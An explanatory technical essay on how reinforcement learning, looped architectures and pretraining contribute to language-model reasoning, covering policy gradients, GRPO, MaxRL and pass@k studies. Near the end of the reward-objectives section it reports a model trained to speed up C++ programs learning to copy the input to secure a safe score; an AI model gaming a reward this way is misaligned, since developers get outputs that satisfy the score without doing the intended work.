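# Sources of reasoning gains in language models: reward on outputs, looped architectures and pretraining

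## How language models produce answers, and where a gain can come from

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Software produces answers, essays and computer programs by running the network repeatedly. Since 2024 these models have become much better at problems that take several steps to solve, such as competition mathematics. Developers can achieve such gains in three broad ways. They can train the model with reward, which means scoring the answers it writes and making high-scoring answers more likely. They can alter the network so that it performs more computation before producing each piece of text. Or they can improve the text the model first learns from.

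### From text to the next token

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and they can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a vocabulary of 154,880. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in one vector per token and passes on an updated vector of the same length. GLM-5 has 78 layers, and each of its vectors contains 6,144 numbers.

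A layer has two main operations. *Attention* compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. This is how the vector for "them" can take in information about what the word refers to. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what attention picks out and what the feed-forward step computes. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them to process each token. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, calls a layer a transformer block, but "layer" is more common in research papers.

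The network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from the last vector that leaves the stack. One run from input to probabilities is a *forward pass*. The software draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. The software also keeps some of attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the "KV cache"), so that each new pass processes only the newest position.

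Take a word problem. A bakery makes 37 rolls in the morning and 48 in the afternoon, and packs them in bags of 5. How many bags does it fill? The answer is 17. Write *x* for the problem and *y* for a complete output made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability that the model writes exactly this output is the product of its token probabilities:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

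The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes in those probabilities have a large effect on long outputs. If a correct derivation has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, it produces the derivation about 21% of the time. At 0.98 per token, it does so about 55% of the time.

Many different outputs end in 17, however. Some are a bare number and some are a paragraph of working. Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, therefore defines the probability of an answer *a* as a sum over the set Y(*a*) of all outputs that express it:

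P(A = *a* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*), summed over every *y* in Y(*a*)

By this definition, a model has become better at the bakery problem if it puts more probability on outputs ending in 17, however that increase came about.

### Writing the working down

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this limit is usually called "depth" and that even today's leading models cannot solve a complex problem in one go. A model can take more steps by writing a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text that comes before its answer. Each token adds another forward pass, and later passes can attend to the tokens already written.

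Wang also uses the sum from the bakery example, 37 + 48, to show why the content of that text matters. The model writes that 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then that 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. In later passes, the model reads the words "carry 1" back through attention, so they store a variable that the network would otherwise have to hold in its vectors. A wrong carry is read back in the same way, and everything after it builds on the error.

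A chain of thought can also include checking. In Raschka's example, the model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back and arrives at 3 and 7. In 2024, OpenAI introduced the practice of training models to write long chains of thought before answering, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Developers now call models trained this way "reasoning models". Wang and Raschka both caution that the written steps may not accurately describe what the network computed, even when they help it reach the answer.

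### The order of training

A model starts with random weights. In *pretraining* it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next tokens more probable. The algorithm reduces the average of −log P(next token) over the text. When the model's probability for a true token rises from 0.25 to 0.5, that token's contribution falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

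*Mid-training* keeps the pretraining task but uses a smaller, more selected body of text, often rich in mathematics and code. The adjustments to the model are usually smaller too. In GLM-5, the learning rate, which sets their size, peaks at 0.0002 in pretraining, falls to 0.00004 by the end of it, and is lowered further to 0.00001 in mid-training. Developers choose mid-training text to prepare the model for later stages. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a first mid-training phase of synthetic and specialised text meant to improve "the starting point for post-training", and a second phase that adds examples of a model reasoning while it carries out tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that mid-training serves to prepare a model for reinforcement learning and not to teach it new knowledge, but text full of worked mathematics can do both.

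The result is the *base model*, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called *post-training*. It commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model again predicts tokens, this time in example answers written by people or other models. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. *Reinforcement learning* comes last. The model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. When a program can do the scoring, by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running the code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

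*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such sequence in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained them on 100 billion, and then used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach them to handle long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR followed. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, the whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including roughly 47 days for the base model. The stages overlap somewhat, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked chains of thought in the mid-training text to prepare the models for post-training.

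### How researchers measure a gain

Three tests recur throughout the research on reasoning:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, much like the bakery problem, that take two to eight steps each.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets strong secondary-school students 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists can answer and other educated people mostly cannot, even with a web search.

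GSM8K and AIME answers are single numbers that a program can check. This makes such problems convenient for RLVR, so much of the evidence about reward comes from mathematics. GPQA Diamond depends more on knowledge, and random guessing scores 25% on it.

### Three things that can change

Current models can add 37 and 48, so the bakery problem stands in here for a problem that a given model gets wrong most of the time.

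Reward changes the objective, the quantity that training pushes the weights to improve. The pretraining objective measures only how well the model's predictions match existing text. If a web page in the training data contains the error "37 + 48 = 75", pretraining makes 75 more likely after that sum. Under RLVR, the model writes, say, eight solutions to the bakery problem, and a program compares each final number with 17. If three are right, training makes derivations like those three more probable. The score applies to the output as a whole, and there is no example text to imitate. The network has as many layers as before, and each token takes as much computation.

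A *looped model*, or recurrent-depth model, changes that computation by applying some of its layers several times before it emits a token. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's description of its first looped model, in which a group of layers "runs for multiple iterations" and each round refines the vectors from the round before. On the bakery problem, an ordinary network might run out of layers after finding that there are 85 rolls, so it would have to write "85" and divide by 5 in a later pass. With a second round through the same layers, the network might do the division too and output 17 directly. Understanding AI suggests that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. A developer can pretrain a looped model on the same text, with the same next-token objective, as an ordinary one.

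Better pretraining text changes what the weights contain. A model trained on few worked sums may have no reliable way to carry a digit, and one trained on few word problems may not connect "packs them in bags of 5" with division. More layers would not obviously help, and neither would reward if all eight of its solutions were wrong, because the program would give them all the same score. Pages of worked solutions could supply the missing method. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, provides good evidence that text can have this kind of effect. It found that adding a specialised mix of text late in pretraining significantly raised scores on many benchmarks. Pretraining material can also include another model's predictions. During pretraining, Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's recorded scores for the 256 most likely next tokens. Muse Spark is a larger model,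 and its scores gave Muse Glimmer far more to learn from at each position than the one token that came next.

### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

The three changes are easy to define separately. Reward and pretraining text both change the weights, through different objectives, while a loop changes how the model computes with its weights. But a benchmark measures only how often the final answer is right, which is Wang's sum over outputs, and any of the three changes can raise that frequency.

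Released models seldom differ in only one respect. Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 2 Instruct, with 32 billion parameters, scored 4.6% on AIME 2024, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size from the same institute, scored 80.6%. The gain on GPQA was much smaller, from 36.4% to 57.5%. Between the two models, the institute assembled new data for every stage of training, fine-tuned on long chains of thought and extended its reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the two AIME scores alone how much each change contributed to the gain.

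Ettinger and colleagues also trained a set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning in between. They first removed any reward problems that overlapped with the pretraining or mid-training text. Because this controlled comparison uses known data and has no intermediate stages, a change in score is much stronger evidence about the effect of reward. Most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot run the same check on their models.

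Even a clean experiment must account for one cause acting through another. Reward can lead a model to write a longer chain of thought, which takes more forward passes, so the computation per answer rises although the computation per token does not. Wang asks whether reasoning comes from the written trace or from the repeated processing needed to write it. Looped models could help answer this because a loop repeats processing without writing a trace, but they also learn from pretraining text, and their developers can train them with reward afterwards.

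The question is whether reward, added computation and pretraining are separate causes of better reasoning, and whether anyone can measure how much each contributes. It became public in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of the performance of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to a technique that Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, identified as recurrent depth. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

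## How rewarding whole outputs changes what is optimised

Pretraining and reward adjust the same weights, but towards different objectives. For a text of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the pretraining loss is

L = −Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁), summed over every position *t*

and training lowers it. Each position has its own term, which depends on the probability of one particular token, the one that actually came next. A page of 500 tokens therefore supplies 500 separate corrections.

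Reinforcement learning takes a prompt *x* and a rule for scoring outputs. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of output *y*, the objective is the expected reward, which is the average score over outputs that the model samples itself:

J = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*), summed over every possible output *y*

Training raises J, averaged over the prompts in the training set. When the score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, J is the probability *p* that the model answers correctly. A model that solves the bakery problem three times in eight has a J of 0.375 on that problem, regardless of what it writes in its working.

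Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe writing an answer as a series of decisions, each of which picks one token. When only the final answer is scored, every decision except the last earns zero, so the total reward is the score of the whole output. They trace the problem of *credit assignment* to this sparse reward, because the score alone does not show which of several hundred tokens made the answer right or wrong.

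### The policy gradient

J is hard to improve directly because it is a sum over more outputs than any computer could list, and because a program that compares a number with 17 returns only 1 or 0, which doesn't show how to change the weights. A short derivation avoids both problems. The gradient, written ∇, gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights along it.

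∇J = Σ *r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇P(*y* | *x*)

= Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇log P(*y* | *x*)

= the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇log P(*y* | *x*) over outputs sampled from the model

= the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) × Σ ∇log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) over the same outputs

The first line holds because the score of a fixed output does not depend on the weights. The second uses the rule that ∇log P equals ∇P divided by P. The third follows because a sum weighted by P is an average over samples, and the fourth because the log of a product of token probabilities is a sum of logs. So a developer can sample a few outputs, score them and estimate ∇J without differentiating the scoring program.

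Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use the same argument to explain REINFORCE, an algorithm Williams published in 1992. They point out that, for one sampled output, the update is an ordinary next-token update on that text, multiplied by its score. If the model writes eight solutions to the bakery problem and three are right, the simplest version of REINFORCE trains on the three correct solutions as if they were example text and ignores the other five.

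### What changes and what stays the same

This training resembles next-token training but differs in large ways. The model now writes the training text, which shifts as the weights change, whereas a pretraining corpus is fixed. The working also has no target wording. One derivation might add 37 and 48 column by column, and another might add 40 and 48 and subtract 3. Both score 1 if their final answer is 17, and training makes each more likely in proportion to how often the model writes it.

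A single score also multiplies the gradient of every token in the output. Suppose a derivation contains two restatements of the question, an error, a correction and then a division by 5. If the answer is right, training reinforces the restatements and the error with the same weight as the division.

The network's layers and the computation in each forward pass stay the same. The formula does not tie reward to a particular stage of training or architecture, although a looped model raises the question of how to share credit among its rounds.

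Supervised fine-tuning on written chains of thought is much closer to pretraining, because it applies the same token loss to worked solutions. If a written solution begins "First add the two batches", the loss penalises a model that would have begun "37 + 48", even though both openings lead to 17. The model does get a correction at every token, and it can learn from solutions it would never have found. But those solutions cost much more to produce than a list of final answers.

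*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) writes the gradient of each of these methods as the average, over tokens, of ∇log P times a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, people select the text and the coefficient is always 1. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes the text, a rule discards outputs with wrong answers, and every remaining output counts equally. Full reinforcement learning adds negative coefficients, which make bad outputs less likely.

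One study compared several of these methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling worked much better when the outputs came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model. The two versions performed about equally well at first, but diverged once the model being trained had moved away from its starting point. Group relative policy optimisation, which also makes bad outputs less likely, did better still. But it also replaced the right-or-wrong rule with graded scores from a trained model, so its gain is harder to attribute to a single change than the gain from sampling the current model.

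### GRPO step by step

Plain REINFORCE is noisy. It pushes up every correct output by the same amount, even for problems the model almost always solves. This is usually remedied by subtracting a *baseline*, a typical score for that prompt, and training on the difference, called the *advantage*. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so ∇log P averages to zero over the model's own samples, and so does ∇log P multiplied by a constant.

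An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Shao and colleagues note that this network is typically about as large as the language model and is hard to train accurately when only the last token gets a score. They introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this cuts the number of models held in memory from three to two, but developers often draw far more samples per prompt than with PPO.

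One round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm freezes a copy of the current model and samples a group of outputs from it for each prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question.
2. A program or a trained reward model scores each output.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage: it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It assigns that advantage to every token of the output.
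5. For each token, it divides the probability under the weights in training by the probability under the frozen copy, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so one batch cannot move the model very far.
6. It averages the results, subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and adjusts the weights to raise the total.

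Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right once. With one score of 1 and seven of 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong output has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Training pushes the model strongly towards the correct output and weakly away from each wrong one.

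With three successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. With seven successes, each success has +0.38 and the one failure has −2.65. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

At the start of each round, the weights still match the frozen copy, so the ratio in step 5 is 1 and its gradient is exactly ∇log P. GRPO then reduces to the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the score. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio was 1 whenever they computed a gradient. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a later model from the same company, gives a version with one ratio for each whole output instead of one for each token.

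Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test, although the questions used for GRPO related only to GSM8K and MATH. A trained reward model scored the outputs, so the run was not RLVR in the strict sense, but the algorithm is the same.

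Doing without the second network has theoretical support. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm that knows the correct baseline at every stage of training. Because the result is asymptotic, it gives less assurance about a single group of eight.

### How a score on the answer reaches the reasoning

If every token shares one score, it isn't obvious why training should favour sound reasoning over lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers a simple statistical answer. Suppose a share *c* of the model's chains of thought are sound. Sound chains reach the right answer with probability *s*, and flawed ones with a lower probability *f*. For a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound chain is then

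(1 − *c*)(*s* − *f*) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With *c* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a sound chain averages about +1.0 and a flawed one about −0.43. Individual flawed chains that end in the right number still get a push upwards, but across many samples the sound ones gain.

The theorem assumes a gap between *s* and *f*, on the grounds that pretraining has already made correct reasoning more likely to lead to correct answers. If flawed chains succeeded as often as sound ones, the advantage would be zero and a score on the answer would carry no information about the reasoning. Flawed chains come closer to matching sound ones on a question with two possible answers than on one whose answer is a whole number up to 999. Scoring each step separately also gives better information, and Shao and colleagues got better results from step scores than from a single score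 at the end.

### Where a penalty for drift leads

The penalty in step 6 uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of log P(*y* | *x*) − log P₀(*y* | *x*), where P₀ is the reference model. Take the reference to be the base model, and let a number β set the strength of the penalty. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, and its exact maximum is

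P\*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To check this, one can rearrange the penalised objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between P and P\*. The first part does not depend on the weights. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P\*, so no other distribution does better.

Suppose the base model gives correct solutions a total probability of 0.02, and the penalty strength β is 0.25. The reward multiplies their weight by exp(4), or about 54.6, raising it from 0.02 to 1.09. Wrong outputs keep their weight of 0.98. After rescaling, correct solutions have a probability of 1.09 / 2.07, or about 0.53. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, that probability would reach only 0.05, and with a weaker one of β = 0.1, it would exceed 0.99.

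The formula only reweights the base model's outputs. If the base model writes one correct derivation twice as often as another, the first is still twice as likely at the optimum. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution with all the wrong outputs removed. A derivation with probability zero under the base model stays at zero for any β, since exp(1/β) times zero is zero.

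Real networks never assign a probability of exactly zero to a token, so the practical limit comes from sampling. A solution that the model writes once in a million attempts will almost certainly be missing from a group of 64, and the program cannot score a solution that isn't sampled. Davis and Recht similarly conclude that no version of policy gradient will make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. The formula also describes an endpoint that assumes unlimited samples and a network flexible enough to represent any distribution. GRPO does not optimise for exactly this endpoint, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty. Experiments are needed to show how tightly the base model limits reward training in practice.

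### The chain of thought as a hidden variable

There is another way to describe the same problem, and it brings reward much closer to pretraining. Split each output into a thought *z* and a final answer *a*. The probability of the correct answer is then a sum over all the thoughts that could come before it:

*p* = P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*a* | *z*, *x*), summed over every possible thought *z*

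This is Wang's sum over outputs with the working and the answer written separately. Statisticians call *z* a hidden or latent variable, meaning something that helped produce the data but nobody recorded. A set of practice problems usually contains the question about the bakery and the answer, 17, but not the working in between.

The standard way to fit a model with a hidden variable is to maximise the log of the probability of what was recorded, here log *p*. Pretraining does the same when it minimises −log P of each true token. The gradients of the two objectives differ by one factor:

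∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, and therefore ∇*p* = *p* × ∇log *p*

With a 0-or-1 score, the expected reward is the model's success probability *p*, so the reward gradient is the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by *p*. Both gradients point in the same direction, but the reward gradient is half the size of the log-likelihood gradient at *p* = 0.5 and a hundredth of its size at *p* = 0.01.

When a model trains on a single problem, the choice between maximising *p*, its chance of solving the problem, and maximising log *p* affects only the size of the step. When it trains on many problems at once, the choice also affects which problems take priority. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 on an easy problem adds 0.01 to the expected reward, and so does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard one. Log *p* rises by only 0.02 in the easy case, but by 0.69 in the hard one. Training on expected reward therefore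 gives little weight to problems the model rarely solves, compared with training on log *p*.

Moving from pretraining to ordinary RLVR thus involves two separate changes. The thoughts become hidden, which forces the model to sample them, and the log disappears. Only the first follows from having no written solutions. A developer can keep the log, because its gradient has a convenient form:

∇log *p* = the average of ∇log P(*z* | *x*) over thoughts that lead to the correct answer

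Maximising the log-likelihood means imitating the model's own successful thoughts, each in proportion to how often it occurs among the successes. The penalised optimum approaches the same distribution of successful thoughts as β goes to zero, if the starting point is the current model.

### Methods that rest on this view

In *STaR*, an early example of rewarding whole outputs, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write its reasoning for each question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. They described the probability of an answer as a sum over the hidden reasoning that could lead to it, and noted that their loop approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

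After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. When only prompted with examples, it had scored less than 1% on two-digit sums. A version trained to give answers without reasoning reached 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

The loop stalled once the model could solve no more of the problems, because failed attempts gave it nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had never seen the hint. This provides training data for problems the model could not solve unaided, but it requires the correct answer, and reasoning written to fit a known answer may be unsound. More generally, *RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical analysis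 of a simplified version of the loop, shows that the probability of incorrect steps entering the training data falls with each round if the pretrained model is sufficiently capable.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, a method for maximising log *p* directly. Because correct reasoning can't be sampled on demand, TRICE keeps one piece of reasoning in memory for each question. At each step the model writes a new one, which replaces the old one if it reaches the correct answer. The model then trains on the correct reasoning in memory. Once the model has solved a question, that question can contribute to training every time it comes up, even if the model solves it only once in a hundred attempts. Plain REINFORCE would use such a question about once in a hundred samples. Phan and colleagues interpreted STaR as a related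 but biased procedure that gives too little weight to difficult questions. On GSM8K, TRICE did better than both STaR and supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by people.

Later work simplified the idea to a one-line change in a standard reinforcement learning program. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) introduce MaxRL, which divides by the number of correct outputs instead of the number of all outputs. If one of eight outputs is correct, plain REINFORCE multiplies that output's gradient by 1/8, while MaxRL multiplies it by 1.

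A finite group cannot reproduce log *p* exactly, because sometimes no sample is correct. Tajwar and colleagues worked out what it optimises instead, starting from a standard series:

log *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …]

The probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one is correct, is one minus this. Keeping only the first term of the series for log *p* gives expected reward. Dividing by the number of successes among N samples gives the first N terms. Extra samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log *p*, while in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) starts from the same fact about successful samples and also develops objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood.

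All these objectives push *p* upwards on every problem, and they differ in how much weight each problem gets. Tajwar and colleagues give formulas for the weights, which produce these values:

| Objective | Weight on ∇*p* | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶)/*p* | 14.9 | 2 | 1.0 |
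| Log-likelihood | 1/*p* | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces noise, but it also changes what is optimised. Davis and Recht showed that it makes GRPO maximise roughly the arcsine of √*p*. Oddly, as the table shows, GRPO therefore gives a problem the model almost always solves as much weight as one it almost never solves.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the log, or any of these other rescalings, to plain *p*. If the network is flexible enough, all of them have the same maximum, at which every answer is correct. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard losses for classification. They add that log *p* is a true likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. This is the case for the bakery problem if one looks only at the final number, but not for a request to write a program. They allow that the choice might still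 affect the course of training.

Tajwar and colleagues trained a small transformer on a million text mazes to compare MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the average of the other samples as its baseline. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, even on a single attempt, although single-attempt success is what RLOO maximises. On GSM8K, with a model of 360 million parameters, GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 passes and kept improving.

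MaxRL equalled or beat GRPO on four tests, using Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer. That reduction depends on a perfect checker to pick out the correct sample. Such checkers exist for formal proofs but seldom for ordinary questions. The team that proposed MaxRL reported these results, and the models are small by current standards.

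Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to graded scores in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from an overlapping group. Their method, TailRL, picks a random threshold and maximises the log of the probability that an output scores above it. With a 0-or-1 score, this is the same as MaxRL. For a maze task, they prepared models that initially found a shortest path at rates ranging from about 1% down to 0.01%. GRPO and RLOO learned well from the better starting points but failed to improve reliably from the worst ones, while TailRL learned even from those.

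Their most revealing test trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. A wrong program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed relative to the original, so copying the input scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of outputs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO soon taught the model to copy the input. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, and the average score settled just below 1. Under TailRL the model made more mistakes but kept attempting real rewrites, and its average score reached 2.92. GRPO and RLOO therefore achieved a much lower average reward than TailRL, even though they are designed to maximise it. Davis and Recht are right that the objectives have the same optimum when every answer can be correct, but here copying displaced the rare faster programs that the model needed to learn from to improve further.

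## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

The exact optimum of the penalised objective only changes the probabilities of outputs the base model can already produce. If real training behaves the same way, a reasoning model is a more reliable version of its base model, and all of its abilities came from pretraining. Several papers published since 2025 report evidence for this view, and others report evidence against it. They do not always address the same claim, because "new reasoning ability" can mean three different things.

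The weakest claim is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, so that it solves a problem in nine attempts out of ten instead of one in twenty. A stronger claim is that the model can now solve a particular problem that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. A third claim is that the model has gained a new skill, meaning a procedure that works on a whole class of problems, including some that were not in its training.

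A model can learn a new skill without becoming able to solve any new problems. For example, learning to carry digits properly is a new skill, but if the model used to get each long sum right by luck once in 500 attempts, every sum was already solvable. A model can also become able to solve a hard problem by memorising its answer, without learning any skill.

### Counting rare successes

Average accuracy barely distinguishes a problem that the model solves rarely from one that it never solves. Researchers therefore give the model many attempts at each problem and report pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ when each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so they draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate of pass@k is then

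1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The result is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain a correct one. Averaged over a test, it estimates how many of the problems the model can solve within *k* attempts.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. With a 5% or a 95% chance, its pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. At large values of *k*, pass@*k* therefore depends mostly on coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at all, and much less on reliability.

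The model that scores higher with one attempt per problem can score lower as the number of attempts, *k*, grows. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still scores 50%.

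Lucky guesses inflate pass@*k* at large *k*. A program that picked AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possible ones would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models do not guess uniformly, but they can still reach the right number through a flawed derivation, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts.

Failures are also hard to interpret. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. More samples lower that bound but never bring it to zero, so no finite experiment can prove that a solution was absent from the base model. With an extremely large *k*, even tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether a problem is within a model's reach depends on the number of attempts allowed.

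### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Another team had trained each model with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt, with no worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

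The trained models did better than the base models on every test when given one attempt. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, perform strongly on AIME, but their initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared.

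The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned. The programming results matter because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. To check for lucky guesses in mathematics, the team took the GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time and manually read every chain of thought that ended in the right answer. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME questions, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six questions are too few to say much about guessing on that test.

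The distribution of scores helps explain the crossing. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the Minerva problems on almost every attempt, but the number it never solved also rose. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences between them. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature to make its outputs as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large *k*, so the loss of token-level variety only partly explains the result.

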